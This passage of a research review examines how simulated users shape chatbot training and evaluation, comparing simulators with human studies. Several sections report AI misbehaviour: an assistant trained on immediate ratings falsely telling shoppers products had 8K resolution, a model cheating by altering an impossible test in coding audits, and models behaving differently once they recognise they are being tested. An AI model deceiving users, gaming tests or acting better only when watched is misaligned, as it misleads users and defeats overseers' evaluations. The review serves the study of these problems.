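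This is plausible, but differences between long and short conversations could explain some of the pattern. The WildChat simulator can end a conversation, so its long conversations may contain more difficult tasks and more dissatisfied users than its short ones. Starting both assistants from identical histories of two, three and four turns would remove that problem. In the human study, the win rate of the assistant trained against the WildChat simulator also tended to rise with each turn, though the estimates for individual turns are imprecise.

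### Which tasks benefit

On WildBench, the assistant trained against the WildChat simulator beat the one trained against plain role-play by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The two did not differ significantly in maths or in coding and debugging. Training with simulated users seems to have changed how the assistant deals with the user more than its ability to solve problems. It improved most at being specific, clear and even-handed.

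The human study used only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator mattered most, so the 58.1% win rate is probably higher than it would be for a typical mix of requests.

### Does a larger simulator help?

Replacing the role-play simulator with a stronger model made little difference to the assistant's performance. With the persona prompt, the assistant met 57.7% of requirements after practising with Qwen2.5-14B, 57.5% with the newer Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B. Assistants trained against the WildChat simulator improved as the simulator grew, meeting 60.7% of requirements when it had 7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a larger role-play model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger trained user simulator learns real users' habits more accurately.

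Using a larger model to play the user seems to have helped a little, since the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B in that role beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of 2.7 points. None of these role-players was a leading model. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison of 24 simulators, the strongest prompted models were also the closest to real users, so they might train better assistants.

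The researchers also measured nine properties of the simulators' messages to see which were associated with better assistants. Assistants were generally better when their simulators were closer to real users in meaning, in the spread of message lengths, and in when they stopped. Average word length and capitalization were not associated with better assistants. These results are only suggestive because there were so few simulators, but they give some reason to doubt that lower-case typing alone would make a role-play simulator more useful.

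### A near-repeat with a much smaller gap

In October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reported a similar experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. It also started from real openings and tested the results on WildBench, but used smaller simulators, built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Simulator in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
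|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | LLM judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | LLM judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with private ratings | LLM judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with private ratings | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

The simulators with private ratings learned to assess each reply before writing the next message. With the same judge, fine-tuning on WildChat without these ratings beat role-play by only 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment by Suh and colleagues. The paper presents its results as agreeing with theirs and concludes that realism matters. The direction agrees, but the 0.8-point advantage is weak support because repeated tests of the role-play assistant varied by about as much.

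Shorter practice conversations may explain much of the difference. The simulator wrote at most two follow-ups here, compared with four in the earlier study, and the advantage of realistic follow-ups seems to grow with each turn. The simulators were also smaller, and the judge rated every turn instead of the whole conversation.

The judge mattered far more than the simulator in this experiment. With a 3-billion-parameter judge in place of the 14-billion one, the role-play assistant met 32.5% of requirements, a drop of 7.3 points. For short conversations, a developer with a limited budget might do better to spend it on the judge. The researchers didn't test any of these assistants with people.

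### Role-play training that did help people

The human study's result for plain role-play seems to contradict an earlier one. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and real users liked the resulting model. Suh and colleagues adapted their role-play prompt and the design of their human study from that paper.

The aim was to make the assistant think beyond its next reply. For each candidate reply, the simulator and an assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns, three times over. The candidate's reward is the average value of the resulting conversations,

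R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + I.

S measures task success, for example how closely the document matches a reference. The middle term penalises length, with λ setting the penalty per token, and I is an LLM judge's score for how well the assistant engaged with the user. Asking a question before drafting can therefore receive a higher reward than drafting immediately, if the simulated user's answer leads to a better document.

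This method also produces preference pairs. At each turn, the highest-reward candidate becomes the chosen reply and a lower-ranked one becomes the rejected reply. The simulated user's response to the chosen reply becomes part of the context for the next pair. For document writing, 500 simulated conversations produced 2,303 turns of training data. The researchers trained one version with DPO on these stored pairs and others with further rounds of simulation.

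In a later test of CollabLLM, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama model. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document as very good, against 39.3% with the original model. People took the longest with the third assistant, the original model prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

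### Reconciling the two results

The studies disagree only about whether training against a plain role-play simulator improves on no training at all. Wu and colleagues didn't try a simulator trained on human messages, so their result doesn't show whether one would have worked better.

The reward probably explains much of this. In CollabLLM's document task, the simulated user is given the finished article as its goal, and the reward measures how close the assistant gets to it. This is like telling the simulated job applicant that the team had six people. Suh and colleagues' simulated user has only a short intent, and the judges score general helpfulness. A poor imitation of a user can still provide a useful signal if its goal is specified exactly.

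CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification more often. On a separate test, it did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. However, it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. A cooperative simulated user is well suited to teaching a model to ask for clarification, because it answers the model's questions sensibly. Learning to cope with someone who won't explain what is wrong requires a less cooperative simulated user.

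Some of the improvement may come from training on GPT-4o's replies rather than from the simulated users. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama, wrote the assistant's side of the stored training conversations, and the participants compared the trained Llama with one that had not learned from GPT-4o. Separating the two effects would require an assistant trained on GPT-4o's replies without the simulated continuations. Wu and colleagues found that their reward worked better than rewards that ignore later turns, but they tested this only with simulated users.

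The human studies also measured different things. Wu and colleagues' participants stayed with one assistant and rated the finished document. Those in the later study chose between two replies at every turn, so they may have picked a full draft over a clarifying question, even if asking the question would have produced a better letter. Both assistants then continued from the chosen reply, so neither could follow its own plan through the whole conversation. The later study could therefore have missed benefits that the earlier one would have detected.

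### When the simulated user also gives the rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users differently, to supply the preference labels. The assistant advises a shopper who can't see the products' features. Llama 3.1 70B plays the shopper, decides what to buy and picks the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these preferences, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on them with DPO, and tested the resulting assistants with people.

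Two shopping assistants were trained on a simulated shopper's ratings of their service. The simulated shopper rated one assistant straight after the conversation and the other after learning whether the product met its needs. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two assistants.

| Result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
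| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Training on immediate ratings can teach an assistant to mislead. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on such ratings told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available.

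This experiment shows that preference pairs labelled by a simulated user can help or harm real people. It doesn't test the simulated user's wording, because participants chose from a few fixed questions and read replies written in advance. It also doesn't show that the simulation caused the harm, since real shoppers who rated an assistant before opening the box could reward the same false claims.

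The participants' first ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, although one assistant was much worse for them. This is a reason to be cautious about any human study that asks only for immediate preferences, including the one by Suh and colleagues. Participants in that study could judge whether a draft read well, but not whether a personal statement would get the applicant a place.

### From practice conversations to stored pairs

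The assistants in the main experiment are very small by the standards of 2026. A larger model may have less need for realistic practice because it already copes with vague complaints, or it may be better at learning a simulator's quirks. The results agree at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to settle the question. The conversations were also all in English.

With reinforcement learning, these assistants, like the booking systems, could also learn what works on one particular simulated user. Training on stored pairs doesn't allow this, so the difference between role-play and more realistic follow-ups could be smaller in preference tuning. Wu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both used DPO with simulated users, but neither study varied who wrote the follow-ups.

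An additional experiment by Suh and colleagues is closer to preference tuning. They trained an assistant without a simulator, using real WildChat conversations cut off after each user message. The assistant wrote the next reply, the same two judges scored it, and training moved on to another conversation. The contexts were fixed and people wrote the follow-ups, as in preference pairs built from logs.

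On WildBench, this assistant beat the one trained with real openings and role-play follow-ups in 57.3% of comparisons and nearly tied with the WildChat simulator's assistant, winning 49.3%. WildBench suits this assistant because, like its training, the test involves a single reply to a real conversation. When the assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, this one scored 0.9 to 2.2 points below the WildChat simulator's assistant, perhaps because its training never rewarded a reply for what happened later in the conversation.

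Using the real follow-ups unchanged, including the logged replies from an outdated ChatGPT, worked better on this benchmark and required no simulated user. This counts against writing follow-ups by role-play when real logs are available. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the follow-ups, since one assistant was rewarded for single replies and the other for whole conversations, and no people tried the simulator-free version.

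## What simulated users do to evaluation scores

Developers use test scores to estimate how well an assistant will do with people, and also to decide which of two assistants is better. A simulated user can fail at the first job and still be good enough for the second. Suppose that assistants A and B would succeed with h_A and h_B per cent of real users, and that a simulator shifts their scores by b_A and b_B points. The difference between the simulated scores is then

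(h_A + b_A) − (h_B + b_B) = (h_A − h_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If overly helpful simulated users raise both assistants' scores by 15 points, both scores are wrong but the difference between them is still right. The ranking is wrong only when the simulator favours the worse assistant by more than the real gap, so assistants with similar real performance are the easiest to misrank. Training can produce this bias, as it did for Suh and colleagues' plain role-play assistant, which improved in simulated tests but not with people.

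### One agent, four simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Simulated customer | Agent success | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

A developer who compared two agents tested with different simulators could mistake this nine-point spread for an improvement in the agent. The first three results are too close to tell apart, so most of the spread comes from Sonnet 4.5. It may be better at playing the customer, or the tasks may have been in its training data, because τ-bench has been public since June 2024.

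The researchers then had roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer on 18 of the tasks. Each person completed four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both sides five times per task, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average on these tasks is therefore 50% by design.

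With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. A gap of five points looks harmless, but it hides larger errors that cancel out. On the tasks that never succeeded in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The paper measures such errors with

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |,

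where sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. Because the formula ignores the direction of each error, nothing cancels. For the American participants it gives 15.1 points, three times the gap between the averages.

Some of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of failing all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), which would put the task in the 0% group. Success with people can't be lower than 0%, so the finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks is weak. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance because errors there could go in either direction, though it rests on only three tasks.

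### A different error for each group

All the groups of participants are compared with the same simulated customers, so a single simulated score can't be right for all of them.

| Participants | Agent success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
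| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exact for the first group and nearly 11 points too high for the second. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the gap between the two dialects widened to 19 points, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It may not come from the dialect itself, because all the participants in one group were White and all those in the other were Black. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

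The researchers also told the simulated customer to use "please", "thank you" and similar polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Each task was run only five times, so some would have changed level anyway, and it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to reduced politeness. Even so, a developer who adjusts a simulator to match one group shouldn't expect it to match the others.

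### When the simulated user causes the failure

Simulated customers can make an agent look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found this "easy mode" in a study with 451 people. Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to determine who was at fault. The simulated customer alone was to blame in 40.0% of the simulated failures, and the agent alone in 48.9%. With people, the customer was to blame in 62.2% and the agent in 24.5%.

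Two fifths of the simulated failures are therefore weak evidence about the agent. Simulated and real failures also differ in kind. A developer who read only simulated transcripts would spend most of their time fixing the agent's own mistakes, but the greater problem with real customers is that they misunderstand the task or do only part of it.

GPT-4o's score on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the user was simulated by UserLM-8b instead of a prompted assistant. The simulator's own errors may have caused some of that drop.

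A simulator that leaves out requirements can also reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant A starts work immediately and solves 90% of tasks when it has all the details, while assistant B first asks whether anything is missing and solves 80%. If the simulated user omits a necessary requirement in 30% of conversations but supplies it when asked, A's score drops to 63% (0.7 × 90) and B's stays at 80%. If real users omit a requirement only 5% of the time, A would succeed with 85.5% of them and be the better choice. The ranking changes when users omit a requirement in about 11% of conversations, so the developer has to know how often real users do so before trusting the result.

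If the simulator can't supply the requirement even when asked, B's score falls to 56% and the two assistants are again ranked correctly, but both scores are far too low.

### Medical advice from the same models

Health advice gives a simulated user more ways to be unrealistic, because the user has to describe symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

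The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the three models. In a third version, GPT-4o played the patient, consulted each model and answered the same two questions.

| Who used the models | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (models alone) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

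The simulated patients reproduced over half of the drop from the models' own performance to people's on naming conditions, but none of the drop on choosing the level of care. A developer relying on either of the first two rows would expect the chatbots to help, but people who used them were worse than the control group at naming conditions and chose the right care no more often.

People's results suffered because they often gave the models incomplete information and were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but far fewer participants included one in their final answer. Conversations typically contained about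 two suggestions, and only a third of all suggestions were correct.

More realistic follow-up turns would help only with the first problem. To reproduce the second, a simulated patient would also have to overlook or distrust good advice as often as people do. Realistic messages alone won't give a realistic score if the score depends on what the user does afterwards.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Bean and colleagues used the simulated result for each scenario to predict the human one. The slopes for choosing the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33, so where simulated patients did 30 points better, people did only 6 to 10 points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative.

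A shallow slope comes partly from the all-or-nothing results, which stretch the simulated scores from 0 to 100, so it doesn't by itself show that the simulation ranks the scenarios wrongly. The flat slopes for conditions are more concerning, though the margins of error are wide with ten scenarios per model. The study used one simulator prompt and models from 2024, so it can't rule out that a better simulated patient would do well. A newer assistant might also reduce the loss of information at the start by interviewing users as a doctor would.

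### Would it be better to leave the user out?

Instead of simulating a user, an evaluation can skip the conversation and give the assistant the whole question. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the two approaches on 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a common benchmark. Paid participants answered the questions by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then tried to predict how often people using each assistant would answer each question correctly.

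| Method | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prompted GPT-4o as the user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o as the user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Adding a prompted simulator made the predictions worse than using no simulated user. The simulator rarely made human mistakes, so it predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions. Fine-tuning it on the participants' conversations corrected much of this, although for Llama its predictions beat those based on the assistant's solo answers by only 0.04. The test questions were new to the fine-tuned simulator, but it had trained on conversations with both assistants. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works for an assistant that people haven't tried yet, which is usually the kind developers want to score.

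The conversations also show how users can narrow the gap between two models. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone, but its lead fell to nine points when they worked with people, or five if the people had first tried the question themselves. People sometimes asked GPT-4o a vaguer question than the one they were given, and it then failed on problems it could solve when given the full text. People noticed and corrected wrong answers more often with Llama. GPT-4o still ranked higher, but someone deciding whether a cheap model is good enough also needs to know the size of the gap.

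### Ranking assistants with user profiles

*SimulatorArena* tests rankings more directly. In 909 conversations, 107 paid workers used nine assistants for maths tutoring or for writing a document, then rated the assistant out of ten. GPT-4o played the user on the same tasks, and another instance of GPT-4o rated the assistants. For each kind of task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document. They ranked the groups by average rating, once using the workers' ratings and once using GPT-4o's, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

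With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of the user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile can cover what the user knows or wants, how they write, and how they interact, such as whether they ask for clarification. The interaction traits alone worked best for tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents. Writing style alone had little effect on either.

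In the document task, the simulator with the full profile agreed better with people's ratings than the one with only a length limit, even though its messages were much further from people's in length. People averaged 32.6 words per message, the simulator with only a length limit averaged 30.5, and the one with the full profile averaged 58.2.

The rating model limits how high these correlations can go. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. The 0.77 for tutoring is therefore close to the limit, but in the document task, using simulated conversations still reduces accuracy considerably.

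The improvement from profiles is probably overstated, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. A user described as often asking for clarification may have done so partly because the tutor was confusing, so the profile can give the simulator a hint about the rating. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation to write profiles from. The researchers later ranked 18 assistants using the same fixed set of profiles for all of them, which is fairer, but they had no human ratings to check the ranking against.

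Some scores in the ranking of the 18 assistants also barely separate them. On the document task, 17 assistants received interaction scores between 8.82 and 9.10 out of ten, and Phi-3 Medium received 5.57. The human ratings in the original document conversations were similar for every assistant except the two Phi-3 models. Much of the agreement with people on that task may therefore come from recognising two weak assistants. That would help developers rule out bad models but not choose between good ones, which is the comparison most of them care about.

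### Correct rankings with the wrong queries

Simulated users agree most closely with human judgement when evaluating search systems, but their simulated messages contributed almost nothing to this agreement. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) built twelve systems that search the web for passages in response to a user's messages. They ranked the systems once by the relevance judgements of human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, and again by the satisfaction scores that a language model given a user's persona assigned to each system's top five passages.

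To compare two rankings, Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Twelve systems make 66 pairs. On the benchmark's 2024 and 2025 editions, τ was 0.91, which corresponds to about 63 pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order. On the 2023 edition, τ was 0.66, which corresponds to about 55 pairs in the same order and 11 in the opposite order.

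These rankings depend on the model's ability to recognise a relevant passage. Removing the persona didn't weaken the agreement, and the ranking doesn't depend on which simulator writes the messages. The 0.91 doesn't show that unrealistic follow-up turns are harmless.

The twelve systems also ranged from good to deliberately poor. Among the six closest in quality, τ was still 0.87 in 2024 but only 0.33 in 2023, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few systems. Zerhoudi and colleagues then added two outside systems for 2023, one of which ranked tenth of 14 under the simulator but third under the NIST assessors' judgements.

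The simulated messages themselves were far from realistic, at 37.5 words on average against 12.8 for the benchmark's human-written ones. To see whether this matters, the researchers ran a keyword search with the simulated user's query and with the real one, then compared the results. They scored the top five passages with nDCG@5, which in its simplest form is

nDCG@5 = [ Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / (the highest value this sum could have),

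where relᵢ is the relevance of the passage in position i, from 1 to 5. A score of 0 means that nothing relevant appeared, and a relevant passage counts for more near the top.

On the 2024 conversations, the human queries scored an average of only 0.016.

| Query written by | Average words | Score above the human queries |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 28 | +0.136 |
| Simulator told to be terse | 9 | +0.087 |
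| Prompted simulator, cut to human length | 11 | +0.071 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | +0.014 |

Only the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shortening the queries removed some, but no more than half, of the bias. People mid-conversation leave out what they have already mentioned, so a keyword search on their latest message finds little. The prompted simulator spells out more of the subject, which makes the search easier, and even its short queries differ from people's. The fine-tuned simulator, trained on human messages, leaves out similar things, and its searches fail in similar places.

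The bias also hides individual failures. On 86% of the turns, the human query found nothing relevant. On those turns, the prompted simulator's query found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's query did so 14% of the time. If a developer required a score of at least 0.05 before release, the system would pass with the prompted simulator (0.15) but fail with human queries (about 0.02) or the fine-tuned simulator (0.03).

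This shows that a ranking can be correct even when the level of the scores is badly wrong, but the size of the bias depends on the set-up. On 41 turns from 2023, where the human queries did better, no simulator had a detectable bias. The search also used each message as written, and a system that first filled in the missing context would probably find more for the human queries, which would narrow the gap. The "real" messages came from the benchmark's organisers, whose idea of a search user may differ from the people who would use such a system.

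### Safety tests in which a model plays the user

Alignment tests use simulated users to measure how often a model misbehaves. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed, an "auditor" model writes the user's messages and simulates the tested model's environment, such as the output of software tools. A judge model then scores the transcript for problems such as deceiving the user. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

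An unrealistic user can lower these scores by revealing the test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also raise them by applying pressure that real users rarely would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) treats the scores as mainly useful for comparison, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour at all. But a comparison is only fair if the models recognise the test about equally often, and they at least differ in how often they mention being tested. Gemini 3 Pro did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models.

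The January 2026 version of Petri is designed to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back for rewriting, and Anthropic's researchers added concrete detail to the scenarios. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of stated suspicion by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned a test in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10.5%. They count only suspicion that the model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

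Most models misbehaved at roughly the same rate when the tests were more realistic. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed the opportunity among the ordinary material in the realistic versions. A more realistic test can therefore produce a lower misbehaviour score even if the model is no safer.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on what the tested model wrote. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw one audit transcript and one real transcript and had to pick out the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would pass as real half the time. Ordinary Petri audits of coding agents passed 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could draw on real system instructions, tool descriptions and code, audits passed 32.8% of the time.

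The exact figures are uncertain. Menon found that judges tend to rate whichever transcript comes second as more realistic, and that audits scored 28 to 45 points higher for realism in the paired comparison than in Sonnet 4.5's own ratings of single transcripts. A result of 4.6% can't have been inflated by that much, so the inflation must vary between transcripts. The real material also helped on two other measures, so the direction of the improvement is more trustworthy than its size.

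Better user messages can't make every test seem real, because the scenario itself may arouse suspicion. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, audits almost never passed as real, even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario raised the share that passed as real to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. In about 1% of responses to harmful requests that people had actually sent to a chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 said they were being tested.

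Each coding audit asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and told it not to alter a test that was impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic audits as in the ordinary ones, so the results did not show that the lack of realism had been hiding bad behaviour. Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. The realistic audits were far from that convincing, since a judge could still pick them out two times in three.

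## Making simulated turns closer to human ones

Developers can try to correct a simulated user's habits by changing its instructions, the finished text, its training, or the choice of simulators, or by replacing simulated messages with real ones. Each remedy addresses different habits.

| Remedy | Habits it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and personas | Front-loading, one uniform manner | Correcting one habit can worsen another |
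| Filters on finished turns | Thanks, copied wording, broken conversations | Can't add the users who are missing |
| Training on human turns | Assistant-like wording, never stopping | Loses track of detailed goals |
| Mixing simulators | Sameness between conversations | Keeps the habits that simulators share |
| Real follow-ups | Anything a model adds to the user's turns | Noise, privacy, silence from people who left |

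### Instructions, personas and the mix of users

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulated user what to hold back. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives its simulated users hidden information and a rule for disclosing it. A simulated writer has the author's notes and a target length, but may reveal only the minimum needed and may not dictate text. In maths, the simulated user has the answer and may point out a wrong step, but may not hint at the solution. In the cover-letter example, a user following this kind of rule would mention the team of six only if the assistant asked about the team or got its size wrong.

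Instructions about tone are less reliable. GPT-5-mini became less polite when researchers asked it to, but it also expressed more doubt than people do. Giving simulated users personas adds variety, but assistants trained with them did only slightly better than those trained with plain role-play.

Personas also don't specify how many users of each kind there should be. If a developer writes ten personas and one of them is curt, a tenth of the simulated users will be curt, whatever the real share is. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, June 2026) proposes GroupPersona, a method that takes the shares from a reference set of conversations. A language model labels each conversation on 12 kinds of behaviour, such as politeness, persistence and how the user repairs misunderstandings. The method then drops labels that follow from others (someone who gives commands to get a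 task done usually writes short messages) and groups conversations by the labels that remain. This produced 73 to 104 groups per dataset. The simulator receives a group's profile, including typical message lengths and turn counts, and plays each group as often as it occurs in the reference set.

The researchers measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the 12 behaviours. GroupPersona scored 0.177 and the best of seven other methods scored 0.234, while two samples of the reference conversations differed by only 0.026. Replacing the real groups with random ones raised GroupPersona's score to 0.245. Leaving the lengths and turn counts out of the profiles raised it to 0.243, so a developer who writes personas should probably include them.

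GroupPersona had an advantage in the comparison because only it had statistics from the reference set. The references were human-to-human dialogues and Reddit threads, half of them rewritten by a language model, so the method still needs to be tested on chatbot logs.

### What a filter can and can't remove

Although filtering can remove thank-yous, it can't add users who are missing from the dataset, and filtering for general quality may even make the data worse. In the GroupPersona study, the reference conversations averaged 6.9 from an LLM judge, while conversations from four of the seven other methods averaged more than 8. Keeping only the highest-scoring conversations would make such a dataset less like real users' conversations.

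Filtering for realism requires a good detector. Meshi and colleagues tested several on ConvApparel, their dataset of shopping conversations. A Gemini model separated human from simulated conversations with 57% accuracy when it was only prompted, and 99% after training on labelled examples. A simple program that counted words and word pairs reached 92%. The trained detector gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human, so a strict filter would have removed almost all of them.

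A detector can also learn patterns specific to one simulator. A detector trained on a prompted simulator's conversations classified 96% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. One trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations still caught 96% of the prompted simulator's. A developer who changes the simulator may therefore have to retrain the detector.

### UserLM-2.0

UserLM-8b sounded more human than prompted assistants but struggled to keep track of details on τ-bench. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) introduced UserLM-2.0, a model trained to sound human and keep track of details.

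They first fine-tuned a model on the user's side of WildChat conversations with at least two user messages. They started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is surprising, because the UserLM-8b experiments had found a base model to be a much better starting point. They then used reinforcement learning. The simulator received a short summary of a user's goal, talked to Qwen3.5-9B for up to six user messages, and earned the reward

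r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

- Quality is 1 if the simulated user avoids copying its instructions, repeating its own messages and slipping into the assistant's role. Otherwise it is 0, which cancels the whole reward.
- Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that the messages express, according to an LLM judge. The judge has the list of sub-goals and the simulator has only the summary, so the simulator can't score well by reciting the list.
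- Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real. Otherwise it is 0.
- Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation once every sub-goal is covered, −0.2 for ending it too early, and 0 for never ending it.

Suppose a user has four sub-goals. A simulated user who expresses three of them, passes as human to the discriminator and ends the conversation too early scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. One who expresses all four and stops at the right time, but writes as if in a business email and so doesn't pass as human, scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The formula therefore favours a natural conversation over a stiff one, even when the natural one leaves out a sub-goal.

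The discriminator reads the summary and the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. When Gul and colleagues included the replies, it could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly, because the real users had talked to different assistants. They retrained it every 25 steps of a 156-step run, on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so the discriminator learned the simulator's new patterns and could still recognize the old ones.

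In the final test, a conversation counted as valid only if it passed the quality check, ended on its own, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals, and scored at least 0.5 on one or more of three detectors. One detector was trained against the simulator used in that conversation, one against all the simulators together, and the third was Pangram, the commercial detector.

| User | Sub-goals covered | Score from its own detector | Passed naturalness test | Valid |
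|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 12.7% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 10.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 25.3% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 9.4% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 96.4% | 100% | 80.2% |

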